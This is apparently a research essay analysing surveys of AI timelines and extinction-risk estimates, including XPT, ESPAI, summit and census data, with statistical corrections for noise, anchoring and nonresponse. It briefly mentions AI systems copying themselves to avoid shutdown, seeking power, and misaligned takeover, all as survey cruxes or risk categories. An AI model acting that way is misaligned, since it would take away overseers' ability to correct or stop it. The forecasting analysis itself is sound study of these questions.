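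The thousand-year forecasts, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned participants, also suggest that the groups disagreed about when things would go wrong, since the sceptics spread the danger more evenly over the period. But these forecasts covered a broader set of harms, which complicates the comparison with 2100. They included misaligned AI halving the population and AI reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10, as well as AI causing extinction by intention, accident or misuse. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. Either they expected most of the danger to come later, or much of the 30% was for harms that fall short of such a catastrophe.

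Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities, and AI's near-term economic effects, weren't strong *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change people's risk estimates. This suggests that AGI timelines don't cause most of the disagreement, because if they did, news about AI progress before 2030 should do a lot to settle it. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether evaluators would find that AI had a specifically dangerous capability, the ability to copy itself and avoid being shut down.

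The participants also began from different assumptions about history. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct. Someone who reasons from those extinctions can be just as worried about an AGI that arrives in 2090 as about one that arrives sooner.

During the project, the concerned participants' median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of the six credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. A powerful new model is usually a reason to expect AGI sooner, so the same release can shorten timelines while the reaction to it lowers risk estimates.

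### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel answered a question about AGI in April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

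The question was whether most expert panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, when. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming the panelists did agree, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those dates leave out the 20% chance of no agreement by 2100, so they aren't quite timelines in the sense of a 50% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% ÷ 80%). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their timeline is around 2057. Comparing 2050 directly with dates from a survey that allows for "never" would make the panel look several years more optimistic about progress than it is.

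The published results don't include an extinction estimate from the same round of questions. The closest is a question about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The panel also forecast when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for eight-hour software tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
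| Expect a somewhat or very positive impact | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |

Across these three groups, people who expect faster progress are more hopeful, the opposite of the expected pattern. But hopeful people can still give substantial risk estimates, and the general public differs from superforecasters in many ways besides its forecasts of AI progress.

In 2022, the AI experts expected advanced AI 14 years earlier than the superforecasters did and were more worried about it. In 2026, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did but were still more hopeful. The definitions and many of the participants changed between the two surveys, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how either group's views changed.

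The panel could provide a much better count of the exceptions, because the same people answer several rounds. The institute has already matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth rounds, to see how their views on AI's importance had changed. If it asked for an extinction estimate in a later round, it could match each person's estimate to their AGI date in the same way.

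## Counting the exceptions in surveys of AI safety communities

The Summit on Existential Security is a small conference that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees for both an AGI date and a risk estimate, and published the correlation between the two. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers.

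The survey defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy. As in AI Impacts' FAOL question, a role counts as automatable once it's feasible to build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them. To measure views on risk, the organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100".

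The median attendee gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033 and put the risk at 25%. (AI Impacts' 2024 respondents put the automation of all occupations at 2098.) The correlation between an attendee's AGI year and risk estimate was −0.25, so people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks. The formulas above use earliness instead of the year, which makes the correlation +0.25.

### What a correlation of 0.25 means for 59 people

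The organisers reported the correlation but no count of the exceptions, so the figures in this table are calculations from their results.

| | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between earliness and risk | 0.25 | −0.01 to 0.48 |
| Variance that the two answers share | 6% | 0% to 23% |
| Off-diagonal share at median splits | 42% | 34% to 50% |

The range for the correlation comes from *Fisher's transformation*, which stretches the scale so that sampling error is about the same size everywhere on it:

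> z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.25 among 59 people, this gives 0.255 ± 0.262, which converts back to a range of −0.01 to 0.48. The off-diagonal shares depend on the assumption that the answers follow a bivariate normal distribution, which is doubtful because the risk estimates have a long upper tail. An actual count could easily differ from 42%, since a share based on 59 people has a margin of error of about 13 points.

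The correlation could be zero, and it is very unlikely to be large. Even at the top of the range, timelines explain only 23% of the variance in these attendees' views on risk. So timelines don't mainly explain why they disagree, if "mainly" means more than half of the variance. Random error in their answers would have to be severe to hide a link that explained more than half.

The attendees may still think delay helps, even though the correlation is weak. The middle half of their timelines falls between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years, and their risk estimates have a standard deviation of 24 points. With a correlation of 0.25, each extra year goes with about 1.5 points less risk (0.25 × 24 / 4). That is slightly more than the 1.2 points a year in elifland's thread, where most people thought delay would help.

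Timelines explain little of the disagreement at the summit, partly because the attendees have similar timelines. If the same slope held in a group whose timelines had a standard deviation of 15 years, the correlation would be about 0.69 and about 26% of people would be exceptions. But that estimate extends a very uncertain slope far beyond the data. With 59 people, the true slope could be anywhere from about zero to almost three points a year.

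### Optimists by the summit's standards

The published totals show that some attendees must have combined an early date with a risk estimate at or below the median. 73% of attendees gave at least a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2035. The median risk estimate was 25%, so at least half gave 25% or less. These two shares add up to at least 123%, so at least 23% of attendees, or 14 of the 59, must have done both. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 36%, or more if many people answered exactly 25%.

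These 14 or more people are optimists only by comparison with the other attendees. Few people would call a 25% chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its power this century optimistic. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a 25% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome would have put a respondent among the most worried tenth. The *concerned* participants in the adversarial collaboration began with a median estimate of 25% for a narrower set of disasters.

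Suppose we use absolute cutoffs and define a short-timeline optimist as someone who expects AGI by 2035 and puts the risk under 5%. No one at the summit qualified, because the lowest risk estimate was 5%. Every attendee therefore counts as high-risk, and the 27% with timelines after 2035 are all long-timeline pessimists. The off-diagonal share is 27%, exactly what chance would produce, so the count can't show whether timelines and risk are linked.

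Those pessimists don't have very long timelines, either. The latest date anyone gave was 2045, so nobody at the summit resembled David, who expects AGI in 2085 and fears it, or Bernard, who also expects it then but doesn't fear it. The survey data allow a comparison between people who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2040, but they don't cover people who think it is half a century away.

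Even the attendee with the latest timeline expected AGI 55 years before the 2100 deadline, so the deadline can't have lowered many risk estimates by much.

### How attendees read the questions

The risk question didn't mention AI, so attendees could include an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. One respondent did mention nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. If two people agree about AI but one is more worried about pandemics, their risk estimates will differ. That difference is unrelated to AGI timelines, so it weakens the correlation.

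The term "disempowerment" caused more trouble. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another said it wouldn't count as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. Two people could expect the same future but give answers on opposite sides of the 25% median because only one of them calls it disempowerment.

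The AGI definition caused a smaller problem of the same kind. Some attendees pointed out that many jobs, such as building work and cutting hair, need something like a human body, so automating 90% of roles requires good robots. One said that asking only about computer jobs would have moved the answers one to three years earlier. That difference is trivial when timelines span a century, but at the summit it could easily move someone across the median, because the middle half of the dates covers only five years.

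### Timelines and funding priorities

The organisers also asked whether the community should spend more or less on several risks than it does now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this risk, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

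This looks like the expected pattern, in which people who expect earlier dates are more concerned about AI, and the organisers said it was more pronounced than the difference in risk estimates. But it is only weak evidence of how dangerous the attendees think AI is. Someone can put the risk at 40% and still want to spend less on misaligned AI because other dangers get too little money. One respondent explained that all the listed issues deserved much more support, so the ratings mostly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Takeover by *people* using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average (+0.78), and 43 of the 59 attendees wanted to spend more on it.

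The split could also come from urgency. Suppose two attendees put the risk from misaligned AI at 30%, but one expects AGI in 2029 and the other in 2040. The first may want to spend all the available money on the problem now, while the second may prefer to build institutions that will be useful in ten years. Because equally pessimistic people can disagree about funding in this way, a split in funding priorities can't replace a table of timelines and risk estimates.

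All 59 attendees agreed to share their answers, so the organisers could show how many were exceptions by publishing each person's date and risk estimate side by side.

### The LessWrong censuses

LessWrong, one of the two forums that hosted elifland's thread, has a much larger readership than the summit had attendees. Its users have run a census of the community in most years since 2009. The 2023 edition had 558 respondents and included these questions:

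| Question | Answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI can do the intellectual tasks of expert humans | 425 | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Year of the "singularity" | 397 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 |
| Chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity | 493 | 30% | 65% | 80% |

The third question is about avoiding a catastrophe, so the median answer of 65% means a 35% chance of one. The question is also a poor measure of AI risk, because it covers catastrophes from any cause and leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control. Someone who fears nuclear war but thinks AI is harmless would count as a pessimist.

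At least 360 people must have answered both the first and third questions, since 425 + 493 − 558 = 360. With that many pairs of answers, the combined share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists would have a margin of error of about five points, less than half the summit's. But the published results list each question separately and give no correlation between the AI date and the chance of catastrophe.

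At least three quarters of those who gave a date expected expert-level AI by 2035, and at least half of those who answered the catastrophe question put the risk at 35% or less. If the people who answered both questions are similar to the rest, these totals imply that at least 25% of them held both views. That is close to the summit's 23%, but 25% is only a minimum, and the surveys asked about different things.

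The count would depend heavily on which event the timeline refers to. With a cutoff of 2035, at least three quarters of the respondents have short timelines for expert-level AI, but fewer than half do for the singularity. "Singularity" usually means a period of technological change so fast that nobody can predict what follows, and a person can reasonably expect it long after AI matches human experts.

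Of the 425 people who gave a date for expert-level AI, 31 answered 2023 or earlier, and some argued that GPT models already qualified. Counting them as early is arithmetically correct, but it expands "short-timeline optimist" to include people who have used ChatGPT, think it already matches experts and aren't frightened of it. These people may have no view about the more powerful systems that worry others.

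The catastrophe question had a further problem, which a respondent pointed out while the census was open. Its title was "P(Global catastrophic risk)", but it asked for the probability of *avoiding* such a catastrophe. Someone skimming could enter 10 to mean a 10% risk and be recorded as giving a 90% risk. If one person in ten made this mistake, and each error moved the person across the risk cutoff, a true share of exceptions of 30% would appear as 34%, because more people who fit the pattern would be miscounted as exceptions than the reverse.

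The organiser copied the 2024 questions for the 2025 census but changed a couple of the probability questions, according to *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025). An analyst who wants to combine years for a bigger sample therefore needs to compare the wording first.

### A large file and a tiny poll

The largest file of individual answers from a neighbouring community comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 68% of respondents considered themselves at least partly members of the blog's community. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents and offers a download of answers from the roughly 5,500 who agreed to make them public. The download leaves out some questions and groups answers to others into ranges to protect anonymity.

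With 5,500 pairs of answers, the margin of error would be little more than one percentage point. That precision helps only if the file has both an AI date and a probability of catastrophe. A rating of how worried someone is can't replace the probability, because a person can be very worried about a 2% chance of extinction. Not all of the blog's readers are part of the AI safety community, so an analyst should count those who work on AI safety separately if the file identifies them.

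A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had a median date of 2035 for AGI, but only 12 people gave a probability for a catastrophe with mass loss of life. Their median was 15%. With so few answers, the combined share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so almost any result would be compatible with chance.

The poll still shows why it is useful to match each person's answers. Respondents also predicted when the world would become "crazy". The median date was about one year after the median date for AGI, but when the organiser compared the two dates each person had given, the gap was about three years.

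### Individual answers with no dates

Individual answers can be used to count the exceptions only if the survey asked about both timelines and risk. Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) includes an anonymised spreadsheet of individual answers, but the survey didn't ask about timelines. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent the survey in May 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and his own, and 44 replied.

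He asked two questions about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first was about a loss caused by humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the second was about a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. He didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so no one can identify short-timeline optimists or long-timeline pessimists from the spreadsheet.

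One respondent answered about 2% to both questions and added that the low numbers didn't reflect doubt about AGI, since the chance of humans achieving it was around 94%. That implies a conditional risk of only about 2%. But the respondent gave no date for AGI, so they could be an optimist who expects it soon or one who expects it late.

The spreadsheet is more useful for showing how much the choice of risk question matters. Another respondent answered 10% to the first question, which is below the median, and 50% to the second, which is above it. Whatever this person's timeline, whether they count as an exception depends on which question is used. The respondent also thought that the most plausible narrow reading of the second question would lower their answer to about 15%, which would put them below the median on both.

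In another survey published that year, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 75 people in the field for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, first at any time and then within 50 years. The median answers were 10% and 5%. Comparing one person's two answers gives a rough idea of when they expect the danger. Someone who says 20% both times places all the risk within 50 years, while someone who says 20% and then 2% places most of it later. This doesn't reveal their AGI timeline, because the second person might expect AGI in ten years and a slow loss of human control over the following century.

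### Wanting AGI soon and expecting it soon

In his 2025 survey, Field asked when people *should* build AGI, not when it would arrive, so his results don't provide the missing timelines. Of his respondents, 23% wanted to develop more powerful systems as fast as possible, 28% wanted AGI soon but not that fast, 42% wanted it eventually but not soon, and 7% wanted it never to be built.

Field found that experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to prefer "shorter AGI timelines", while those who see it as an uncontrollable agent are more cautious about deploying it. The timeline finding is about when experts want AGI, not when they expect it. People who think AGI is safe will naturally want it soon, whatever they believe about how hard it is to build. The finding therefore doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon are the optimists, which would reverse the usual assumption.

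His data suggest that the two are nearly unrelated. The correlation between how soon people wanted AGI and how strongly they agreed that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about" was 0.09, which is not statistically significant. Agreement with that statement, the closest thing in the survey to a forecast, had a correlation of 0.33 with thinking catastrophic risks overstated.

Knowledge of AI safety research may also influence people's fears. Experts who knew more about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks were overstated. That correlation was −0.23, not much weaker than the one for thinking AGI is far away. Familiarity with the idea did not correlate significantly with thinking AGI is far away, so it probably explains a mostly separate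 part of the disagreement.

Field's sample also mixes AI safety researchers with other researchers. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and estimated that about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through a fellowship in Cambridge.

That small group of safety researchers may account for a good part of the 0.33 correlation. On a scale where 5 means "strongly agree", they averaged 1.9 for the claim that AGI is too far away and 1.6 for the claim that the risks are overstated. The academics averaged 3.2 and 3.3. Even if the two answers were unrelated among safety researchers and among everyone else, combining the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.12. Removing that effect lowers the 0.33 to roughly 0.24 and raises the formula's predicted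 off-diagonal share from 39% to 42%. The calculation is approximate because it treats everyone outside AI safety as having the academics' average views.

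## Correcting for framing, anchoring, noise and who answered

Mixing two ways of asking the same question can weaken a correlation, just as mixing researchers with different average views can create one. AI Impacts calls its two formats for HLMI timelines *fixed-probabilities*, where people give dates, and *fixed-years*, where they give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent forecaster would have the same timeline in both, but in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format.

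*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' 2016 survey, reports format effects in every question about dates and in the pilot studies. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The cause is also unclear, but respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years in a question may take those numbers as a hint and spread their probabilities over the whole period.

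Equal weights are reasonable for a headline forecast, but pooling the formats misclassifies some people as early or late. The median timeline was 20 years among people who gave dates and 40 among people who gave chances. If answers are equally spread out in both formats (on a logarithmic scale), the pooled median is about 28 years, or 2051. About 64% of the people who gave dates then count as early, compared with 36% of the people who gave chances. Someone with typical views is therefore counted as early or late depending on which format the software picked. Splitting each format at its own median reclassifies 14% of the sample.

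This changes the total only slightly, because most of those people are near the middle of the answers in their own format. A true off-diagonal share of 33% would appear as about 34%. Absolute cutoffs cause more distortion. If "early" means HLMI within 20 years, half the people who gave dates count as early, but on the same assumption only about 23% of those who gave probabilities do.

### Anchoring

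*Anchoring* is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published an extreme example from an experiment with college graduates. One version of the question asked for a percentage. The other first listed the odds of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

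The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% with the first version of the question and 1 in 15 million with the second, a 750,000-fold difference. Grace and colleagues describe the effect on estimates of existential risk from AI as also nearly six orders of magnitude. The second version changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered more.

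With a cutoff of 5%, at least half the people who saw the first version would count as high-risk, but probably very few of those who saw the second would. A median split would avoid this problem if the examples divided everyone's answer by the same number, but they would probably shift people with no settled view far more than people with firm opinions, which would change who is above the median.

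Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to their own respondents, though they think expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. They also point out that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so further examples of rare events probably wouldn't lower the answers radically. AI Impacts adds that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1. It's hard to see why they would enter 5. If answers of 5% really stand for tiny probabilities, the many answers of 10% and 50% also need explaining.

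The whole-number argument is a good reply to the idea that respondents rounded up. It is a weaker reply to Joshua Blake, who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He suspected that many people wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and he treated the published median as an upper bound on what AI researchers believe. But the lower numbers don't necessarily reflect respondents' beliefs any better. A list that includes death by lightning suggests that extinction belongs among freak accidents, and AI Impacts doubts that answers given after such a list are any more reliable.

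### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

The scenarios described in a question can also influence the answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes.

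In November 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this "slow" future was already very fast, that panelists had nothing slower to choose, and that describing it as the minimum might lead them to treat it as a baseline. One of the report's authors replied that panelists were asked which scenario would *best match* reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The author agreed that the published results should include the words "best matching" and said the panel was running its own framing tests.

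A second objection was that the institute had misinterpreted the answers. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. Suppose one forecaster is sure that 30% of panelists will say "rapid", because experts always disagree. Another sees a 30% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will say "rapid", and a 70% chance that none will. Under the institute's squared-error scoring, the best answer for both is 30%, though they expect very different futures.

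The institute changed the text after a second user, titotal, took up the point. According to the update in *Introducing LEAP*, the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute's researchers defended the design because it lets them score answers against the panel's later verdict, and they said the error had no large effect on their findings. That seems fair for the report as a whole. But these answers would be a poor substitute for a timeline when counting exceptions, because they mix a view about AI with a view about the other panelists.

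### Fives, tens and zeros

On ESPAI's question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 58% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more and 38% gave 10% or more, so 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Most of that 20% probably wrote exactly 5%, since people rarely write 6% or 8%. At least 8% of all respondents must have written exactly 5%, because the median was 5% and 42% of respondents answered below that.

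Whether "high risk" means "5% or more" or "above 5%" therefore changes the count considerably. If half the sample has early timelines and the two answers are unrelated, the expected shares are:

| "High risk" means | High-risk respondents | Short-timeline optimists | Long-timeline pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 58% | 21% | 29% |
| Above 5% | 38–50% | 25–31% | 19–25% |

Long-timeline pessimists outnumber short-timeline optimists in the first row, but the reverse is almost certainly true in the second. Published figures aren't always clear about which rule applies. Grace and colleagues describe the same extinction answers once as "greater than 10%" and once as "10% or higher", and the difference matters because many people presumably wrote exactly 10%.

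A cutoff that hardly anyone gives as an answer, such as 7%, avoids most of the problem. For timelines, 15 or 25 years is a better cutoff than 20.

Answers of 0% are harder to interpret. Someone may write 0% because they think a catastrophe is impossible, or because they think the chance is one in a million and assume the form requires a whole number. AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers it received would be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about machine consciousness, tried to prevent this ambiguity by telling respondents that 0% means certainty that something will never occur.

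Confusing the two kinds of zero doesn't affect a table with a 5% cutoff, because both fall below it. It matters more when an analyst takes logarithms or ratios of the risk estimates, since zero has no logarithm. Dropping the zeros would remove the most confident optimists, including any with short timelines. The analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but 0.1% and 0.0001% can give quite different correlations. A rank correlation avoids both steps because it uses only the order of the estimates and can include zeros as they are.

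### How noise creates exceptions

A respondent who answers in a hurry may write 2040 on Monday and 2050 on Friday without having changed her mind. Suppose each recorded answer is the person's settled view plus a random error:

> recorded earliness = E + e
>
> recorded risk = R + f

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the settled views, they don't change the covariance, which measures how far the two answers vary together. But they do make each answer more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it shrinks. An answer's *reliability* is the share of its variance that comes from the settled view, for example Var(E) / Var(E + e). The standard deviation of the settled view is then the standard deviation of the recorded answer times the square root of the reliability, which gives:

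> observed r = true r × √(reliability of timeline × reliability of risk)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25. Under a median split, this raises the off-diagonal share from 33% to 42%. The table uses the arccos formula to give the observed share for other values.

| True correlation | No noise | Both reliabilities 0.8 | Both reliabilities 0.5 |
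|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42% | 44% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 37% | 42% |
| 0.71 | 25% | 31% | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 33% |

If the link between timelines and optimism explains half the variance (a correlation of 0.71), very noisy answers would raise the combined share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists from 25% to 38%. An observed share of 35% would then be compatible with the timeline-driven account, even though it looks too high. Random noise can't push the share above 50%, so a share clearly above that needs another explanation.

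The best way to measure reliability is to ask the same people the same questions again a few weeks later. For the risk answers, ESPAI allows a rough substitute, because nearly everyone answered both the question about "extremely bad" outcomes and one of the extinction questions. If the two measured the same belief, with independent errors and equal reliability, the correlation between them would equal that reliability. They differ in wording and format, so the true reliability is probably somewhat higher than the correlation. ESPAI has no second HLMI question that would allow the same estimate for timelines.

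Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from uncertainty within individuals and about half from disagreement between them. A forecaster can be very uncertain and still answer consistently, so this split does not imply a reliability of 0.5. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2090 may give the same figures every time she is asked.

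Once the reliabilities are known, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities undoes the shrinkage. The correlation for leaders at the 2026 summit was 0.25, so both reliabilities would have to be as low as 0.35 for timelines to explain half the variance. But because of sampling error, the range for that correlation extended to 0.48, and at that value reliabilities of 0.68 would be enough.

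### A general mood

Errors can also push both answers the same way, as Heninger's general factor of doom would. Suppose mood accounts for a quarter of the variance in each answer and the answers are otherwise unrelated. The correlation will be 0.25 and the off-diagonal share 42%, the same as in the example with a true correlation of 0.5 and a lot of noise. So we can't tell from the off-diagonal share whether the answers have a substantial link weakened by noise or no link apart from mood.

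The XPT provides some evidence of general gloom. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. But they might have had reasons other than gloom, such as believing that governments handle every new danger badly or that AI will help people make biological weapons. The finding also covers only risk estimates, so it doesn't show that gloom affects timeline forecasts.

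An analyst with the XPT file could use the nuclear estimates as a rough measure of mood and calculate a *partial correlation*, which is the link between earliness and AI risk among people with similar nuclear estimates:

> partial r = (r(E,A) − r(E,N) × r(A,N)) / √((1 − r(E,N)²) × (1 − r(A,N)²))

If earliness correlated at 0.25 with AI risk and 0.2 with nuclear risk, and the two risks correlated at 0.5, controlling for nuclear risk would lower the correlation between earliness and AI risk to 0.18. The implied combined share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists would rise from 42% to 44%. Controlling for nuclear risk corrects too much if people fear nuclear war partly because they expect powerful AI soon.

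ESPAI's two question formats also help check for respondents who simply give bigger numbers than others do. In the fixed-years format, a big number means a high chance of HLMI, so these respondents seem worried and seem to expect HLMI early. In the fixed-probabilities format, a big number means a long wait, so the same habit makes them seem to expect HLMI late, though still worried. A link between short timelines and worry that appears only in the fixed-years half could therefore come from this habit rather than from beliefs about AI.

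### The 85% who didn't reply

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. They offered $50, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

AI Impacts also used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Most of these characteristics had little to do with respondents' views, but women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates and higher extinction estimates. AI Impacts argues that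 correcting for the missing Asian researchers would make the forecasts earlier and more worrying.

Weighting can correct for characteristics like these, but not for opinions, because the opinions of people who didn't reply are unknown. Some researchers stayed away because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, objecting that the survey didn't say how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer such emails from strangers, and suspected that junior people, who get less email, are more likely to respond.

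Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers see extinction as a real concern. AI Impacts notes that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction. In 2024 it asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Of the 12 who answered, two were trying to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as calls to slow AI down.

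Under Grace's post, one commenter argued that a 15% response rate is too low to rule out bias, and that many medical journals ask for at least 60%. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. He thought a factor of three was implausibly large, since the biggest demographic differences were around a factor of 1.5, and suggested that the true share might be 30% or 50%.

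Even a factor of three might hardly change the off-diagonal share. Imagine that 60% of high-risk researchers have early timelines and 43% of low-risk ones do, and that a person's risk estimate affects whether they respond but their timeline doesn't:

| | Respondents | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10% or more | 40% | 20% |
| Short-timeline optimists | 26% | 35% |
| Long-timeline pessimists | 16% | 8% |
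| Off-diagonal share | 42% | 43% |

The total is stable, but the balance between the two groups changes completely. A survey with this bias would greatly understate how far Chitras outnumber Davids.

Selection that depends on both answers distorts the results more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and those people may also expect AGI sooner. Suppose people like Bernard, who expects AGI late and isn't afraid of it, respond half as often as everyone else. If timelines and risk are unrelated and the four groups are the same size, 57% of respondents will be short-timeline optimists or long-timeline pessimists. This difference in response rates alone can make people with earlier dates appear *less* worried.

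### People who have thought about it

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little or very little. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether thinking about the topic makes people more worried or worried people think about it more. Either way, people especially interested in the topic don't explain the headline figure, because the median was still 5% among those who had hardly considered it.

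The preprint also reports a larger difference: 71% of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. This comparison isn't reliable enough to use, because given the group sizes, those two groups would account for about 1,000 of the about 1,030 respondents who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none among people who had thought a moderate amount.

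### Samples that choose themselves

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how far an audience can differ from a professional sample. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

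Before the talk, the audience's median answer to a version of ESPAI's open-ended extinction question was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The Harvard question included an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and it offered seven ranges instead of a blank space, so these differences may explain part of the gap. But 93% of this audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who saw the same statement in 2024.

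After the talk, 29 of the 89 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one. An event of about an hour changed more than a third of the answers, so for an audience like this one, the share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists could depend on whether people are surveyed before or after the talk. The survey didn't ask for an AGI date, so it can't be used to count either group. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity with the topic and risk estimates before the event, whereas ESPAI did show a difference. Newcomers who go to a talk with that title are probably already worried.

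AI safety communities select their members in a similar way. The usual result is *range restriction*, a narrow spread of answers like the similar timelines that weakened the correlation at the summit. If the sample's timelines are *u* times as spread out as the wider population's, and selection depends only on timelines, the correlation becomes:

> restricted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

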